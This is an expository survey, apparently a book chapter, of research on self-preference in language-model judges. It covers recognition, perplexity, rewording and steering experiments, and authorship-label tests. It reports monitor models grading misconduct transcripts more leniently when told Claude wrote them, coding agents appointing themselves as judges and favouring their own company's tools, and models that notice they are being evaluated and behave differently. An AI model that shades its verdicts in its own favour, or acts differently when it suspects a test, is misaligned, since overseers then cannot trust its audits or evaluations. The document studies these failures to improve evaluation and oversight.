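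Familiarity explains more of the family effect. On average, judges assigned each word or word fragment about twice the probability in their own family's text as in other families' text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't show that familiarity caused the preference, because related models share many other traits that could make their text both more predictable and more appealing to one another.

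A family effect of this size would count as self-preference in any study that compares a judge's own text only with text from unrelated models. The medical ranking study described earlier is probably an example, since its judges seem to have favored their siblings' answers almost as much as their own. But a sibling is an imperfect control because it is often larger or smaller than the judge, so the quality of its text differs. To correct for that, a judge from another family has to rate the same two texts. Families can also overlap, because developers can train a model on text from a competitor's model.

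Related models usually also share a character, meaning the dispositions and values that developers train into a model. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and asked them to score the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family. Judges with different characters can therefore score a story differently without favouring models like themselves.

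### Choosing the human texts

Human writing is still useful as a comparison, particularly when the judge will have to choose between human and machine work. It works best when the human and machine texts are as similar as possible apart from who wrote them.

Topic is the easiest to match, and both human-text studies did so by using two descriptions of the same person or item. The facts also have to match. An experimenter can give the human writer and the model the same notes, ask both to use only those, and then check both texts for additions. Length has to match within each pair, because matching only the average or setting a permitted range can still pair texts of very different lengths. Summaries in the résumé collection, for example, range from three words to 1,216.

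Differences in polish are harder to remove. Real résumés contain typos and stray characters from file conversion, which a judge may fairly mark down. A human editor can reduce this difference by proofreading, but if a model does the editing, the text becomes partly machine-written and no longer works as a human comparison. It also helps to choose writers good enough to win about half the time. If a judge rejects 98% of the human texts, almost every model summary wins, so comparing summaries against the same human text can hardly show whether the judge prefers its own to other models'.

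Writing from before late 2022 is almost certainly human, but if it was public, the judge may have seen it in training. The résumés come from a public dataset, and the film summaries come from Wikipedia and describe films made before 2013. A judge may prefer such text because it is familiar, which would hide a preference for machine prose. In the film experiment, the model may also have learned the plot from the same summary its own was compared with. Recent unpublished writing avoids these problems, but the writer may have used a language model. The safest choice is probably to commission new texts and watch people write them, which is expensive and limits the experiment to a few hundred pairs.

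## Recognition, familiarity and style

A judge that isn't told who wrote each text may favour its own text over equally good text by others because it recognises that text as its own. Two other possible explanations don't depend on authorship. The judge may favour any text it finds predictable, which would include its own because the words are ones it would be likely to produce. Or it may favour the style, whoever wrote the text.

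### The news-summary experiment

Most work on recognition starts from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Both datasets include human-written summaries, which are one sentence long in XSUM and three or four short highlights in CNN/DailyMail.

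In the pairwise version, a model was shown its own summary next to one by another model or a person. It was asked in one prompt which summary it had written, and in a separate prompt which it preferred. Each score is the average probability the model gave to its own summary over both orders of the pair. In the single-text version, the model was shown one summary and answered yes or no when asked whether it had written it. It separately rated the summary from 1 to 5.

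GPT-4 had pairwise recognition scores of 67% on XSUM and 75% on CNN/DailyMail, where 50% is chance. Its preference scores were 71% and 91%. GPT-3.5 scored 54% and 48% on recognition, and Llama 2 scored about 51% on both datasets. Llama 2's answers depended almost entirely on the order of the summaries. When shown one text at a time, only GPT-4 could tell authors apart to any real extent, but it still labeled nearly every text, including its own summaries, as another author's work.

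To test whether recognition leads to preference, the researchers changed recognition by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using articles they kept out of the test. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and still others to answer "1" every time or at random. These are some of the results for GPT-3.5:

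| Training | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 58% | 48% | 43% |
| Own summary, on 500 XSUM articles | 90% | 90% | 74% | 75% |
| Own summary, on 500 CNN articles | 76% | 79% | 96% | 97% |
| Longer summary, on CNN | 57% | 57% | 17% | 19% |
| More vowels, on CNN | 61% | 59% | 18% | 17% |
| More readable summary, on CNN | 45% | 42% | 62% | 63% |

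Among the fine-tuned models, preference increased almost linearly with recognition. Llama 2 learned to recognize its own text less well than the other model did. Its recognition scores after 500 examples ranged from 45% to 79%, although the paper's summary says that both models passed 90%.

The controls lie on the same line, which Panickssery and colleagues take as a sign that fine-tuning itself introduced no confounder. A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuned models respond the same way to the recognition and preference prompts, which are almost identical and both ask for a "1" or a "2". A model trained to pick the longer of two summaries may keep doing so whatever the question. Its recognition and preference scores will then match, and both will be low if its own summaries are usually the shorter ones. Training a model to pick its own summary could have the same effect. Each pair of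 scores in the table is nearly equal, as one would expect if the trained model treated both prompts as the same question.

Fine-tuning can therefore show that a change in one behaviour carries over to another, but not that a judge that hasn't been fine-tuned favours its own text because it recognises it. The researchers acknowledge that they have not proved the cause. They also didn't collect human ratings of the summaries, and all three models they tested are long obsolete. When Roytburg and colleagues later re-ran the experiment with stand-in answers, GPT-4 voted for its own losing summaries less often than for other models'.

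### How well newer models recognise their own text

The results for newer models depend heavily on how the experimenter asks. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. The models then had to name the author of each text from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these models wrote only 40% of the texts. At one point, GPT-5 reasoned that GPT-5 couldn't be the author because OpenAI had not released it yet.

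The same models also answered yes or no to whether they had written a text. They were right 82% of the time on short texts and 72% on long ones. Always answering no would have scored 90%, because only one text in ten was the model's own. That is a harsh standard for a model without that information, but several models answered no to nearly everything and so recognised hardly any of their own texts.

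Models recognize their own text more accurately when they can compare two texts. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested 21 models on summaries, chat answers, safety-related questions and code. They told each model that it had written half of the texts, or one text in each pair. Accuracy came close to 100% when the other author was a much weaker model and fell below 50% when it was a stronger one. In pairs, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points that the judge's Arena leaderboard rating was above the other author's.

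When asked which of two texts they wrote, models probably pick the one they think is better. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Davidson and colleagues found models choosing the answer that seemed best to them, regardless of who wrote it. St. Amand and colleagues later asked models which text was better instead of which they had written, and the answers were much the same. One set of scores explained 61% to 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the type of text.

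The idea that recognition causes self-preference has a serious problem, because the influence could run the other way. If a judge prefers its own text in 70% of pairs, and on a recognition test labels whichever text it prefers as its own, it will score 70% without recognising anything. Across many such judges, recognition scores and preference rates would be perfectly correlated.

To allow for quality, St. Amand and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy against an author with the same leaderboard rating. These are the estimates for seven models:

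| Judge | Two texts | One text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 52% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% |

Average accuracy was 60% with two texts and 54% with one. Most models are near chance when they see a single text, while a few do quite well with pairs. Even the high figures may overstate recognition. The leaderboard reflects human preferences, but a judge that favors its own style more than people do will still rate its own text higher, and can identify it correctly on that basis without recognizing it.

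The same study repeated the fine-tuning experiment with a ranking test. The researchers trained three small models to recognise their own text, then had them rank answers to the 805 requests in AlpacaEval. When the training used pairs of chat answers, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by 0.76 places and Qwen 3.0 30B by 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B moved its own answers down under five of seven kinds of training. The upward shifts can't be mere repetition of a trained reply, because ranking answers is too different from choosing between "1" and "2".

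St. Amand and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's text as its own, after which it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. They see this as evidence that preference follows believed authorship rather than style. But a model that learns to pick Qwen's text also learns to pick the features that mark it, and could rank text with those features higher without any belief about who wrote it. Training another copy of GPT-OSS on the same pairs, with a question that doesn't mention authorship, would help distinguish the two explanations.

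### Signs of recognition that a model doesn't report

A model that can't identify its own text may still process it differently. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about each next word while reading answers that five chat models gave to the same 20 prompts. Every model was most certain when reading its own answers. The difference was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. It was also absent in models that had been trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants.

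When asked, the models could also say whether someone else had inserted text into their reply, but this ability relied on a different internal mechanism. A judge that scores poorly on a recognition test may therefore still treat its own text differently from other text. The study measured next-word predictions, not verdicts on quality, so it doesn't show whether the extra certainty makes a judge more lenient.

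### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. If *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to each successive word or word fragment, based on everything before it, then

perplexity = exp[ −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n* ]

Suppose a model gives each word in "The kettle is boiling" a probability of 0.5. The sentence has a perplexity of 2, as if the model had been choosing between two equally likely words at each step. If the last word is instead "sulking", with a probability of 0.002, the perplexity rises to about 8.

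A model's own text usually has low perplexity for it because the model chose words to which it assigned high probability. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked whether low perplexity alone could explain self-preference. They used 33,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and eight models as judges.

They first measured the bias:

bias = share of the judge's human-preferred answers that the judge also prefers − share of the other models' human-preferred answers that the judge also prefers

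GPT-4 agreed with humans in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs (94.5%) where they preferred its answer, and in 118 of the 278 pairs (42.5%) where they preferred the other answer. The bias is the difference between these rates, 0.52, the highest of the eight. This equals the deserved rate plus the undeserved rate minus one, as used earlier for checkable answers, with human votes as the truth.

Human votes are noisy, however, and this measure is very sensitive to noise when one author usually wins. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90% of pairs, and voters pick the better answer 90% of the time. When a voter prefers the other answer, that answer is better only half the time. A flawless judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 50% of the votes against it, and would appear to have a bias of 0.49. Much of GPT-4's measured bias of 0.52 could therefore come from mistaken votes.

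The analysis of perplexity doesn't depend on this measure. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer. They excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because the method requires access to a model's word probabilities. Four of the six remaining judges (Koala, two versions of Vicuna and a model from the Open Assistant project) favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Newer Llama models did too, although they had written none of the answers.

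The researchers then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that didn't. At a given difference in perplexity, each of those same four judges was about equally likely to choose an answer whether the judge or another model had written it.

If that is right, it matters only partly whether the judge wrote the text. For example, a judge might add a point to any text with a perplexity below 3. Nearly all of its own text would qualify, as would much of the text by related models, some by unrelated models and very little by people. The judge would then show self-preference, family preference and a preference for machine prose, even though its rule doesn't refer to authors. Barring it from rating its own text would remove only part of the problem. Awuni and colleagues found that adjusting for familiarity removed 61% of the family effect, which is consistent with this explanation.

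### Where familiarity falls short

These results are correlations, so judges may be responding to other qualities that tend to accompany low perplexity, such as fluent grammar and conventional structure. Perplexity also explains only part of judges' preferences. In comparisons of answers in different languages, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity, which explains 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge still favoured English over Chinese answers when their perplexities differed by the same amount.

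Pombal and colleagues tested the familiarity explanation on nine open-weight judges by comparing wrongful passes only among the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity for each judge. If familiarity were the whole cause, the ratio of wrongful passes on a judge's own text to those on unrelated models' text should fall to 1. It was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for instruction-following. The uncertainty range for code is wide (1.10 to 2.61), and texts in the same quarter can still differ considerably in perplexity.

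They also asked the judges which texts were their own. For code, the ratio was 1.88 on the judge's own texts that it recognised and 0.72 on those it didn't. For medical answers, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78. This is weaker evidence for recognition than it looks, because a judge that labels good work as its own will do so for the programs it judges correct, and those are the ones it passes.

Researchers can also remove style altogether. Chae and colleagues had judges rate selections instead of prose, and self-preference was no longer significant after controls, although a judge's own selections should be familiar to it.

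### Rewording the answers

An experimenter can also change an answer's wording while keeping its content. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words from QuALITY. Each answer was a letter with a short reason. They kept only pairs in which one letter was right and the other wrong, and discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. When their own answer was wrong, judges were more likely to choose it if they also identified it as theirs (correlation 0.63).

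Llama-3.3-70B, which was not a judge, then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. These are the results for four of the nine judges:

| Judge | Votes for own wrong answer: before | After | Recognition: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
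| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Mahbub and Feng checked whether the two synonyms had simply made the answers worse. They had the judges compare the same answers when neither was their own, and the synonyms had much less effect. In 2,500 comparisons, human annotators saw no difference in quality between the original and reworded answers.

The experiment gives good evidence that the judge's own choice of words matters, but weaker evidence for recognition, because familiarity would produce the same result. A model's own text consists of words it rated as likely, so swapping in a synonym usually makes that text less likely under the model, while the same change in someone else's text has a less predictable effect. Recognition also explains Mistral-Small's results poorly, because that model rarely picked out its own answer yet voted for its own wrong answers about as often as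 Kimi-K2 did.

In a second experiment, the judge's model paraphrased the rival's right answer, so both answers were in the judge's words. Mahbub and Feng expected self-preference to fall further, but both self-preference and recognition rose. They concluded that once the styles match, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with. That explains why some self-preference remains, but not why it increased. When paraphrasing, the judge's model may have weakened the case for an answer it disagreed with.

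They also changed the style of programs and checked that the output stayed the same. Llama-3.3-70B then rejected its own wrong programs in favour of GPT-3.5's right ones 55% of the time, up from 23%. Its recognition score in the same comparison rose only from 13.6% to 14.3%. The samples are small, but this suggests that style affects preference through something other than recognition.

### Crossing content and wording

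A fuller design varies content and wording independently. The judge model and another model each answer a question, then each rewrites both answers in its own words without changing their claims. All four resulting texts have been rewritten once, so none has the advantage of being an untouched original. The judge model and several outside judges then score each text blind. Subtracting the outside judges' average score for a text from the judge model's score measures the judge model's leniency toward that text and largely removes the effect of any damage done by rewriting.

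Each explanation predicts a different pattern of extra credit:

| The judge responds to | Own content, own wording | Own content, rival's wording | Rival's content, own wording | Rival's content, rival's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the content | High | High | None | None |
| Liking for its own style | High | None | High | None |
| Familiarity | High | Some | Some | None |
| Recognition | High | Only if it takes the text for its own | Only if it takes the text for its own | None |

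The familiarity explanation gives an intermediate prediction because a text's predictability depends on both its content and its wording. With an open-weight judge, the experimenter can measure the judge's perplexity on each text and check whether the extra credit it gives varies with perplexity. To test recognition, the experimenter has to ask the judge in a separate conversation which texts it wrote.

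Suppose the extra credit in the four cells, from left to right, is 1.0, 0.2, 0.7 and 0 points. The effect of wording is the average of two differences, one for each content:

[(1.0 − 0.2) + (0.7 − 0)] / 2 = 0.75

The effect of content is [(1.0 − 0.7) + (0.2 − 0)] / 2 = 0.25. This judge responds mainly to wording. If it gave 1.0 in the first cell and 0 in the others, it would be rewarding the combination of its own content and wording, as expected of a judge that needs both to recognise its text.

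Style and familiarity are harder to separate, because a judge's usual style is also the one it finds most predictable. A test could have both models rewrite everything in the same imposed voice. G. and Lindsey instructed five models to write as pirates, and each was still most certain when reading its own pirate text. If the judge still favors its own wording after the rewrite, its usual style is unlikely to be the reason.

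Mahbub and Feng came closest to this design. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and a rival model had answered correctly, and had each model write the reason for the other's answer. After this swap, the three stronger judges chose the right answer more often, which the researchers attribute to the judges' preference for their own writing. The weaker judges chose it less often. Both results would also follow if stronger models write more convincing reasons, whichever answer they defend. Showing the same swapped answers to outside judges would test this explanation.

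Rewriting can also change whether a solution is correct. A model that rewrites another model's faulty solution may fix the error or introduce a new one. Questions with checkable answers are safest, because a program can confirm that each rewrite keeps the original result.

### Changing the judge's activations

An experimenter can change the judge instead of the text. As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and adding a fixed list, or steering vector, to them can shift its behaviour. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues tried this in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) on Llama-3.1-8B as it compared its own XSUM summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three outside models decided by majority vote which summary was better.

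They built one kind of vector by averaging the activations behind unbiased verdicts and subtracting the average behind biased ones. They found another kind by searching for numbers that made the desired verdict more likely. Each kind came in a blind version and a version for prompts that labelled the summaries. The table gives the share of verdicts that each method reversed:

| Method | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
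|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, blind | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, blind | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised vector, labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% |

An ideal method would reverse every vote in the first column and none in the others. The averaged vectors reversed most of the judge's votes for itself, whether or not they were correct, and left most of its votes for GPT-3.5 unchanged. Telling the judge to choose the other summary would have much the same effect. Fine-tuning corrected fewer undeserved votes but was far more selective. Adding a reminder about self-preference to the prompt corrected no undeserved votes.

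Barzdukas and colleagues changed the verdict, so their experiment can't show whether recognition produced it. A vector for recognition itself would be more informative. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Ackerman and colleagues found one in Llama-3-8B that makes the model believe or disbelieve that it wrote any text it reads. An experimenter could add this vector while the model scores a text for quality, then subtract it and have the model score the same text again. The wording and its perplexity would be the same both times. A higher score with the vector added would therefore suggest that the model is more lenient when it believes it wrote the text, provided that random vectors of the same size had no such effect.

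## Telling the judge who wrote the text

In a label experiment, the judge scores the same text in two separate conversations. The experimenter tells the judge in one conversation that it wrote the text, and in the other that another model wrote it. Since the text and the judge's severity are the same both times, any consistent difference in the scores must come from the label.

However, this experiment measures only how a judge reacts to a statement about authorship. Suppose a judge adds a full point to any text in its own style and ignores authorship labels. It will give a text the same score under both labels, so a label test will show no bias, even though the judge favours its own work in blind comparisons. Another judge could favour text labelled as its own, ignore style, and pass every blind test. Label tests matter most when the judge can see who wrote the text, for instance in a commit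 record, a file header or the prompt itself.

### Story ideas without prose

Chae and colleagues ran a blind experiment and a label experiment on material that contained no writing by any model. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 items from a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. The same ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether there is a point worth telling) and "dimensionality" (how far the items depend on each other). A simple classifier could still identify the model behind 50.7% of the selections, compared with 10% for guessing.

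In the blind experiment, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, while Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 points lower. Much of this reflected the quality of the selections, since nearly every judge rated Kimi's highly. The additive model described earlier corrects for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges. Its self-bonus fell from +0.181 to +0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, the two judges that barely varied their scores.

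Chae and colleagues conclude that blind self-preference disappears under these controls, but their robustness check, which kept all ten judges and let the self-bonus differ between them, supports a weaker conclusion. The average bonus was still +0.181 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.44), with a standard deviation of 0.41 across judges. So there is no clear average preference, but some judges may well favour their own selections and others mark them down.

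For the label experiment, the researchers found 40 pairs of selections for each judge. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, which the judge had scored almost equally when blind: within 0.25 points on average and within one point on each dimension. The judge then scored each selection on its own, three times under each label. The opening line called it either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". These are the average scores:

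| Who made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 | +0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | +0.43 |

The statistical model was

score = β₀ + β_L × label + β_A × actual author + β_LA × label × actual author + constant for the judge + constant for the selection

With the label and the actual author each coded as 1 for the judge and 0 for another model, the table gives a label effect of 0.43 points (β_L), an authorship effect of 0.02 (β_A), and an interaction of −0.01 (β_LA). Only the label's effect is distinguishable from zero. It is larger for originality (0.53) and dimensionality (0.57) than for coherence (0.29) and tellability (0.32).

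The tiny β_A confirms that the matching worked, which is how Chae and colleagues use it. It is not further evidence that judges lack a blind self-preference, because the researchers matched pairs on the judge's own blind scores. If a judge overrated its own selections by half a point, the matching would have paired them with selections that were actually half a point better, and β_A would still be close to zero.

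### Reward or penalty

The difference between two labels doesn't reveal whether judges raise their scores for their own work or lower them for other models' work. Chae and colleagues therefore compared each labelled score with the judge's earlier blind scores:

| Judge | Shift under "your own selection" | Shift under "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
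| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

All ten judges gave higher scores when the text was labeled as their own. Six of them both raised the scores of their "own" selections and lowered the scores of the others. Across all ten judges, the average increase was 0.15 points and the average decrease was 0.28, so about two thirds of the label effect is a penalty on work attributed to another model.

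That split depends on whether the blind score is the right baseline. Both labels said that a language model had made the selection, but the blind prompt did not. If that information alone lowered scores by 0.07 points, the true reward and penalty would be roughly equal. The published example of a labelled prompt also says that the model chose the items as the most useful for writing a story, which the blind prompt omits. Neither of these differences from the blind prompt affects the 0.43-point gap between the two labels.

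A judge could reasonably use the label when it finds the selections hard to assess, because the author's general ability is relevant evidence, as an examiner might consider a student's record in a borderline case. If judges used the label this way, the self-label should raise scores most where the judge is good at the task. But Qwen3.6-35B and Grok 4.3 scored their own selections well below other models' when blind, and both still gave higher scores under "your own selection". Qwen's gap of 0.65 points was the largest of all. Reasoning from ability could explain these higher scores only if both models badly overestimated their own ability.

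Chae and colleagues repeated the label experiment on 90 research proposals, after Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten them all in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Judges may see more novel proposals as harder to carry out. Relative to the length of the scale, the overall effect is less than a third of the effect for story constraints.

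### Transcripts attributed to Claude

Anthropic runs a label test on its own models because it relies on Claude to report misconduct in transcripts of other Claude models. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes the set-up. A weaker model from Anthropic's small Haiku class produced synthetic transcripts of an agent at work. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself more permissions or misleading the user. A grader was told that the transcript came from Claude or that it came from another frontier model, and then scored how safe the behaviour was. None of the graders had produced the transcripts, so none could recognise its own work.

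The test has four variants. The system prompt either tells the grader that it is Claude or doesn't, and the grader either reasons before scoring or scores at once. These are the results that Anthropic has published for each grader, on a ten-point scale:

| Grader | Extra leniency when told that Claude was the author |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when reminded that it was Claude |
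| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four variants |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Less than 0.1, not distinguishable from zero |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None measurable in any variant |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 |

The figures for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 come from Anthropic's May 2026 system card. The figure for Mythos 5.1 comes from the September 2026 card, where Anthropic calls the model the first since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. Opus 4.7 was also tested in the story experiment, which allows a rough cross-check. The effects were similar in size, though the two tasks were very different. The model's scores differed between the two labels by 0.30 points in the story experiment, or 5% of the range from 1 to 7, and by at most 4% of the scale in Anthropic's test.

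An average shift of 0.1 points could mean that the grader is slightly more lenient toward every transcript attributed to Claude, or that it rates one transcript in fifty 5 points too high and the rest correctly. Audit averages would be the same in both cases, but in the second the grader might miss the rare, serious misconduct that an audit is meant to catch. The distribution of the shifts therefore matters as well as their mean, and Anthropic has published only the means.

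Anthropic also concludes more from the label test than the test can support. For the May card, Opus 4.7 scored how well four Claude models followed Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic acknowledges that the scores may inherit the grader's biases and that a model may benefit from reasoning the way its grader does. It then cites the label test as a reason to doubt that bias explains much of Opus 4.8's high score. But a grader can prefer familiar reasoning without being told who wrote it, and a label test can't detect that preference. A bias towards the name "Claude" also wouldn't distort this comparison much, because all four models are Claude models.

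### Names and reputations

Telling Claude that "Claude" wrote a text is different from telling it "you" wrote the text, because a name carries a reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had three models judge blog posts that those models had written. The models judged each post with no label, with the true author's name, and with each of two false names. The name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of who had written the post. As Chae and colleagues point out, this makes Claude look biased towards itself and Gemini look self-critical.

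The double subtraction used earlier for texts also works for labels. Suppose every judge adds 6 points out of 100 for the name "Claude" and takes off 6 for "Gemini". Claude and Gemini then both score the label "Claude" 12 points above "Gemini", and subtracting one gap from the other leaves zero. Any difference that remains is the sum of the bonuses the two judges give their own names. Chae and colleagues avoided shared biases about model names by naming no model, but a judge may take "another language model" to mean a weak one.

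A filename can also suggest to the judge who wrote a text. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three models to score the writing in four of his own unpublished documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename, for example from "Document.md" to "Document_from_Claude.md". He repeated each combination 152 times, for a total of 10,944 scores. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol scored a document 0.04 points lower under its own family's name than under a rival's, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored it 0.10 lower, and Gemini 4 Argon scored it 0.05 higher. Popov notes that these label effects are far smaller than the shifts of about 12 percentage points in the experiment with blog posts.

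Sonnet's average combines large effects in opposite directions. Naming Sonnet as the author lowered the score it gave a chapter of a popular book by 0.56 points and an article on junior chess by 0.49, but raised the score it gave an exam answer in economics by 0.75. The reported standard error of the average, 0.02, is small because Sonnet scored the same four documents many times. If the documents are treated as the sample, the standard error is about 0.3, and four documents are too few to show even whether the average effect is positive or negative.

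Popov then had the three model families write 90 texts on 30 subjects. The second experiment measured both a blind preference and a label effect in the same judges:

| Judge | Extra score for its family's text, no author named | Extra score for its family's name over a rival's, on its family's text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

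The middle column corrects for each judge's severity and each writer's general quality, but not for taste. Someone who ran only the label test would report that Sol has almost no bias, although its blind preference is many times larger than the label's effect. The medical ranking study fits this pattern, since showing the judges every author's name slightly reduced their preference for their own answers. All three of Popov's judges also scored the 90 texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under a model's name than under a person's. It is therefore quite plausible that judges penalize work they know a machine wrote, which would complicate the split between reward and penalty in the story experiment.

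The effect of a name also depends on how the judge receives the file. Popov ran a small side test with Sonnet and the economics answer. The name "Claude" raised the score by 0.69 points when the filename was in the prompt, as in the main experiment. The name changed the score by 0.01 when another Claude model started the Sonnet sessions and passed on the text, and lowered it by 0.28 when Sonnet opened an uploaded file. The test covered only one document and one judge, but a developer who wants to know how a grader behaves in a product should test it in that product.

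### Changing who the judge thinks it is

An experimenter can also keep the labels the same and change which model the judge is told it is. For example, the system prompt can tell a Gemini model that it is Claude before it scores texts labelled "Gemini" or "Claude". If the judge is responding to reputation, it will favour the same name under either identity. If training has made it prefer its real developer's models, it will still favour "Gemini". If it favours whichever model it takes itself to be, its preference will switch to "Claude".

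Some variants of Anthropic's test use part of this design by reminding the grader that it is Claude. With the reminder, Haiku 4.5 became more lenient towards transcripts by "Claude", as one would expect if the preference depends on how the judge identifies itself. Without a reminder, a named label can fail because the judge doesn't connect the name with itself, as when GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as an author. Assigning a false identity also has a weakness, because the judge may treat it as a request to play a part and act as it predicts Claude would.

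*The Quiet Bundling* tested two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex. Each agent graded 25 Python snippets of varying quality, attributed at random to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Neither meaningfully favoured code attributed to itself. Claude graded code labelled "Claude" and "Codex" about equally, and Codex graded code under its own name very slightly higher. Both preferred code labelled as human.

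The same agents strongly favoured their own companies when they chose a supplier. When asked to write a program that calls an AI model, Claude Code used Anthropic's tools more than 80% of the time and Codex almost always used OpenAI's. When asked to appoint a model as judge in settings such as contract disputes, each nearly always appointed itself. Choosing familiar tools is different from overrating one's own work, but a model that grades fairly could still choose itself as the judge.

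Much of Claude's preference came from the product the model was running in. When the prompt recommended a competitor as judge, Opus 4.6 still chose itself 92% of the time in Claude Code, but only 7% of the time when the researchers called the model directly. It likewise chose Anthropic's tools more than 80% of the time in Claude Code, but only 22% when called directly. Claude Code supplies its own system prompt and a list of built-in skills. One of those skills concerns Anthropic's tools, and Claude cited it in its reasoning.

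### When the judge notices the test

The main threat to a label experiment is that the judge may detect that it is being tested for bias. A prompt that names the author includes a fact that should not affect the grade, and a capable model may notice this and correct for it, or even overcorrect and mark its own work down. Suppose a judge favours text labelled as its own by 0.5 points, but recognises the test in four runs out of five and then grades fairly. The measured bias would average 0.1 points, although it would be 0.5 points in ordinary use, where nothing suggests a test.

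There is some direct evidence that models notice such manipulation. In one run of *The Quiet Bundling*, the prompt gave Claude invented figures that favoured OpenAI's tools. Claude reasoned that "the benchmarks seem designed to push toward OpenAI" and chose Anthropic's anyway. While training Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that the model speculated about what a grader would check in tasks that never mentioned a grader. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated.

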